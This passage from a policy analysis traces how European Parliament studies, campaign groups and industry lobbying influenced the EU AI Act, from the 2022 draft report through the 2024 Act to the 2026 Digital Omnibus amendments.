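- Authorities lose the power to let a system onto the market without a conformity assessment in exceptional cases, such as threats to public security.

None of these is among the three studies' main recommendations. The link between the CE marking and data protection fits Codagnone and colleagues' general advice to clarify how the Act relates to the GDPR. The data protection authorities had argued more specifically, in their joint opinion of June 2021, that compliance with data protection law should be a condition for the marking.

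The rapporteurs did not change Article 43, which sets out who carries out the assessment. The company with the CV-screening software would still assess its own product. The data protection authorities had asked for outside assessment of high-risk systems as a general rule, so the question was open. A policy department study could have helped by estimating what outside assessment would cost or how many notified bodies it would need.

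One change does match the AIDA study's criticism of the rule on complete and error-free training data. Under the draft report, data would instead have to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and as complete as possible. In their explanatory statement, the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, attribute most of the clarifications on data and on the division of responsibilities to "concerns expressed by industry". This is the closest they come to identifying their sources, and the statement does not mention any study.

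### The history of "biometrics-based data"

The term "biometrics-based data" is the strongest candidate for direct influence from the studies. Wendehorst and Duller's study proposed it in August 2021, and eight months later the draft report defined it as data about the body or behaviour that "may or may not allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Benifei and Tudorache added the term to the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, as the study had recommended. They also extended the definition of emotion recognition to cover the detection of "thoughts" and "states of mind", which fits Wendehorst and Duller's concern about mental privacy.

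The label itself and its place in the two definitions suggest a link to the study, but much of the rest of the definition is weak evidence for one. Its reference to "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural signals resembles Wendehorst and Duller's definition of biometric techniques, as quoted by Digital Watch, but both texts follow the GDPR's definition of biometric data. The draft report's examples include voice, gait and keystrokes, which the data protection authorities had already listed in June 2021.

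Campaign groups wanted the same change. Access Now's *Prohibit remote biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces*, which five organisations including EDRi drafted, calls for the Act to define "biometrics-based data" and use the term in its definition of biometric categorisation. The paper gives the examples of software that infers gender from the smell of sweat or ethnic origin from skin colour. It cites the data protection authorities' opinion but not Wendehorst and Duller.

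The undated paper could still be a source, even though Access Now seems to have posted it in May 2022, after the draft report. In it, the groups discuss only the Commission's text and ask for the definition as though nobody had tabled it yet, so they may well have written it before 20 April and sent it to members before it was posted.

The wording is a small clue to where the term came from. The campaigners wanted it to capture only data outside the GDPR's definition. The article in the draft report covers data whether or not they identify someone, as Wendehorst and Duller had proposed, but the accompanying recital calls them "additional data", which is closer to the campaigners' version. The rapporteurs could have drawn on both. The campaigners may also have taken the term from the study and passed it on, in which case it would have originated in the study even if neither rapporteur had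 read it.

The term was already in the rapporteurs' text, so the amendments that other members tabled in June 2022 came too late to be its source. Parliament kept the category in its position of June 2023. *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*, the law firm Bird & Bird's comparison of the three institutions' texts, uses the spelling "biometric-based data", as parts of the draft report already had.

#### Where Parliament did not follow the study

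Wendehorst and Duller had also proposed a definition of "biometric inferences", a section on restricted applications, and bans on total surveillance and on violations of mental privacy. The draft report contains none of these. If the rapporteurs did use the study, they took one useful definition from it but not the legal structure around it.

Parliament eventually moved in a different direction from Wendehorst and Duller, who wanted to allow live facial recognition under strict conditions. The draft report did not change the Commission's rules, but Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that amendments under Tudorache's name in June 2022 would have deleted the recitals on the exceptions for police. The position that Parliament adopted a year later banned live identification in public places altogether. It also banned identification from recordings, except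 for prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation (Pingen 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*).

### Claims of influence by campaign groups

On 5 May 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) announced that Parliament had embraced its recommendations. ICCL (2022) wrote that it had advised legislators in Parliament and the Commission, and that the draft report included many of its key amendments. It described the draft as the committees' negotiating position, although the committees had not yet debated it. A campaign group has an interest in claiming influence, but ICCL at least reported direct contact with the people writing the text.

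AlgorithmWatch published a more cautious joint statement, which compared the draft report with nine recommendations that 123 organisations had signed in November 2021 and found both progress and remaining gaps. As with the studies, such a comparison can show agreement but not who persuaded whom.

After the vote of June 2023, EDRi welcomed the bans on live facial recognition, emotion recognition in key sectors, biometric categorisation and predictive policing (reproduced in EUbusiness, 2023). On these points Parliament ended up much closer to the campaigners than to the experts it had commissioned, who had mostly preferred regulation to bans.

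## What reached the final Act, and the studies before the 2026 amendments

The trilogue began in June 2023 and ended with a deal that December. The negotiators kept much of what Parliament had added, but narrowed several bans and dropped some of the remedies.

| Issue | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban covers private bodies | Same (Article 5(1)(c)) |
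| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban only on predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police use, with exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) |
| Identification from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | High-risk; police need authorisation (Article 26(10)) |
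| Insurance | Eligibility for health and life insurance is high-risk | Risk assessment and pricing for both are high-risk (Annex III, point 5(c)) |
| General-purpose AI | Duties for developers of foundation models | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful (Articles 51 to 55) |
| Individual remedies | Complaint, court action, explanation | Complaint and explanation (Articles 85 and 86) |
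| Collective redress | Link to the Representative Actions Directive | Same (Article 110) |

On insurance, the final text is closer to the Slovenian compromise of 2021 than to Parliament's position. An AI system that sets health insurance premiums now counts as high-risk even if the insurer accepts every applicant. The final text still omits claims assessment, which the Slovenian text also covered.

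The remedies are weaker than Parliament wanted. The final Act dropped the draft report's three- and six-month deadlines and the right to take the authority to court. A rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and can complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. This falls well short of the clear remedies that Codagnone and colleagues had recommended.

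Under Article 25, a small company that turns a language model into a CV-screening tool still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but the model's developer now has to give the company documentation on what the model can and cannot do.

Parliament's biggest loss was its proposed complete ban on live facial recognition. The final Act sets strict conditions instead, which is closer to Wendehorst and Duller's advice than Parliament's position was. But the negotiators reached this result by returning to the Commission's original approach, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the advice influenced them.

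Benifei and Tudorache also failed to win the Commission the power to add new areas to Annex III. Under Article 7, it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, although it can now remove uses too. Article 112 requires the Commission to review Annex III and the list of bans every year. Wendehorst and Duller had recommended regular reviews of the bans, but they also wanted the Commission to be able to update the list on its own. Under the Act, changing that list still takes a new law.

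### What happened to "biometrics-based data"

The term "biometrics-based data" is not in the final Act. Article 3(34) instead defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's draft also required that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification, but the final text omits this condition. The definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation both refer to biometric data, so the omission widened them as well.

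The effect is similar to what Wendehorst and Duller wanted, except that biometric data must still be personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable person. If the camera in a shop's advertising screen takes a picture good enough to identify a passer-by, the duty to inform people now applies, even if the software only estimates age. A screen whose pictures are too coarse for anyone to identify the person still falls outside the definition, although the 2021 study's category would have covered it too.

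The recitals, which explain a law but are not binding by themselves, make the change less clear. Recital 14 of the text adopted by the European Parliament and the Council says that biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition, which still includes the condition. But it also says that biometric data can be used to categorise people and recognise their emotions, which favours the wider reading.

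The final Act also dropped the draft report's references to "thoughts" and "states of mind", and its definition of emotion recognition covers only emotions and intentions. The study's idea therefore survived mostly in substance, without its vocabulary. Its influence is harder to trace because a deletion leaves no distinctive wording in the Act to link back to the study.

### Standards and conformity assessment in the final Act

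The final Act kept several of the rapporteurs' smaller changes almost word for word. Article 40 calls for a balanced representation of interests in standards work, and Article 10 requires training data to be free of errors and complete, but only "to the best extent possible". Certificates last four years for Annex III systems and five for products.

The proposed link between the CE marking and data protection became a statement in the provider's declaration of conformity. The draft report had deleted the power to let a system onto the market without an assessment in exceptional cases, but that power is in Article 46 of the final Act.

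The final Act kept self-assessment as the Commission had proposed it, so the company with the CV-screening software still checks its own product. Article 6(3) lets providers of some Annex III systems argue that their product poses no significant risk, but not providers whose product profiles people, as a ranking tool does.

### The ITRE study of October 2025

By autumn 2025 Parliament had reorganised its policy departments. The Policy Department for Transformation, Innovation and Health produced a study on the Act for the industry committee (ITRE), and the Policy Department for Economy and Growth later produced one for IMCO. Matteo Ciucci, who had also handled the AIDA study, was the official responsible for the ITRE study.

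Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, examined how the Act fits with the EU's other digital laws. The five authors, from the law firm Timelex and the consultancy GNKS Consult, relied on legal analysis and existing literature. They concluded that each law was reasonable on its own, but that together they created duplicate, inconsistent or unclear duties, which small firms would find hardest to handle.

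A public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses certain high-risk systems, and it often needs a data protection impact assessment as well, with a different threshold and supervisor. Incident reporting rules also overlap. A hospital might have to report the same incident under the AI Act, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the GDPR. Codagnone and colleagues pointed out the overlap with NIS2 in 2022, and Graux and colleagues thought the final Act could have dealt with it more directly.

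Graux and colleagues also criticised the Act's basic design. The Act uses standards, conformity assessment and the CE marking to protect fundamental rights. These tools come from product safety law, and protecting rights requires different expertise and methods. An inspector can test a lift's brakes by loading it to its limit, but no comparable test establishes that a hiring tool respects the right to non-discrimination. They added that an assessment before sale may miss harm that appears much later, and that providers have an incentive to play down risks when they classify their own systems.

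Earlier studies had mostly left out this subject, but this study's treatment of self-assessment is unreliable. One passage limits self-assessment to systems outside Annex III, or to Annex III systems for which harmonised standards cover all the requirements. But Article 43 allows it in seven of the eight Annex III areas, with or without standards. The study's annex recommends monitoring whether self-assessment remains acceptable, but doesn't suggest how.

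The annex also recommends technical standards where the Act overlaps with other laws, for example to keep records traceable when customers move their data to another provider. But the study makes no recommendation on completing the harmonised standards under Article 40, which it describes as unfinished but "a matter of continued proper implementation". Within months, the missing standards were the main official reason for changing the Act.

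The recommendations that they did make fall into three periods:

- **Short term, without new legislation:** joint guidance from the data protection authorities and the Commission's AI Office, shared templates for impact assessments, and better coordination between supervisors.
- **Medium term:** a simpler test for high-risk systems, lighter duties for the organisations that use them, and possibly exemptions in sectors that already have strict rules.
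- **Long term:** common principles and general digital laws, which in the ideal version would not include a separate AI Act. The authors themselves called this model naïve for the short or even medium term.

The study was not intended as a call for immediate action, because the Act did not yet fully apply and nobody could measure its effects. It came out on 30 October, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA*. The Commission proposed its amendments 20 days later, so it had probably settled most of their content before the study came out.

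### The IMCO study of February 2026

The Commission's package of 19 November 2025 contained a bill on data, privacy and cybersecurity and another to amend the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. IMCO and LIBE again shared responsibility for the AI bill, with Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as rapporteurs. This time one of the lead committees had requested a study of the bill. None of the three early studies was both about a bill and requested by a lead committee.

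In *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), of the research firm Visionary Analytics, assessed both bills using published reactions, the legal texts and expert interviews. They found broad support for some measures, including simpler conformity assessment and central supervision of some large AI systems. Their main criticism was that the Commission had not carried out full impact assessments, so legislators could not easily tell who would gain and who would lose.

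Four of their points on the AI bill matter most here:

- **Deadlines:** High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most Annex III systems. The Commission wanted them to start six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. Companies would find it hard to plan if they could not predict that decision.
- **AI literacy:** The Act obliged companies to make sure that staff understood the AI systems they worked with. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with encouragement, which could lead companies to neglect training.
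- **Sensitive data:** More companies would be able to process data on, for example, race or health to detect bias, which made safeguards and supervision more important.
- **Testing:** The bill left open how much legal certainty companies would gain from a new EU-level test scheme, or "sandbox".

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė advised Parliament to demand better evidence for each major change, prefer guidance and standards over new legislation where possible, and check whether authorities had enough resources. They also recommended enforceable safeguards and attention to the geopolitical context.

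Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė reported that experts and interest groups disagreed about whether the package was simplification or deregulation. They warned that parts of it could weaken protection, but did not give an overall verdict. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"*, which dates the study's publication to 24 February, goes further than the study.

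### What Parliament did with the advice

The two committees voted on 18 March 2026, 22 days after the IMCO study came out. They approved their report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The study was too late to shape the rapporteurs' first draft, but members had time to use it in the final negotiations.

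PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reports that the committees replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. This change addresses the study's concern about planning, but the rapporteurs' draft of 5 February already contained fixed dates, according to Xpert.Digital. Mandarà and Gogni write in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that Parliament published its proposed amendments on 10 February, two weeks before the study.

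Members also had a political motive. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described doubts in Parliament about giving the Commission more control over the timetable and enforcement. *Digital "Omnibus"* (Ermert) reported that almost all political groups had criticised the wider package by early February.

#### The delay and the missing standards

A delay would have been on the agenda without either study. In July 2025, 45 European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked the Commission to postpone enforcement. Germany and France also pushed for more time, while 52 civil society organisations and experts opposed any delay.

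The companies argued that without harmonised standards or common specifications, providers would have to interpret the Act's vaguer requirements themselves, and those selling facial recognition systems would also need a notified body. Countries were late in setting up the system for approving such bodies. Recital 2 of the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the delays in standards and in the approval system as causes of a heavier burden than expected.

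Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most Annex III systems.

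#### Literacy, sensitive data and evidence

The committees' report, the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept a legal duty for companies but reduced it to supporting their staff's AI literacy. The final regulation requires companies to "take measures" to support it. This compromise is weaker than the original Act but stronger than the Commission's proposal, and it is consistent with the IMCO study's warning.

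The committees accepted the wider use of sensitive data to counter bias, but only where "strictly necessary" and under the safeguards that already applied to high-risk systems. The final regulation keeps both limits. This fits the study's call for enforceable safeguards, although the committees took theirs from the existing Act.

The call for better evidence had less effect. To justify weakening the literacy duty, the Commission had written that "data indicate" an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The committees deleted that sentence in March. It returned in recital 8 of the final regulation, which still doesn't identify the data.

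#### Overlapping rules

The committees added a recital on the need for authorities to avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. It remains in the final regulation as recital 4 and is close to the ITRE study's main short-term advice, but it sets up no procedure for avoiding these problems. The regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which should make part of the high-risk test easier to apply.

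A more substantial change lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product laws already provide equivalent protection. For machinery, the AI requirements move into the Machinery Regulation, according to BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*. Graux and colleagues had suggested considering similar exemptions, but their example was companies that use AI in highly regulated industries, not manufacturers.

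The law professor Philipp Hacker had already raised the issue in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that analysed conflicts between the Act and sector rules. Graux and colleagues list that study among their references. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) was meanwhile pressing for immediate changes to what it called the "heaviest compliance machinery".

One of the most visible changes, a ban on AI "nudification" tools, is unrelated to either study's recommendations. These tools create realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's proposal did not change the list of bans, but the committees added this one, and the final regulation extended it to child sexual abuse material.

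#### Declared input

The committees' report has a two-page annex headed "Declarations of input", where Parliament's rules require rapporteurs to name the interest representatives and non-EU authorities whose input they included. The annex is a better record of lobbying than anything in the 2022 draft report. It is less useful for tracing the studies, because rapporteurs don't have to declare research that Parliament itself commissions.
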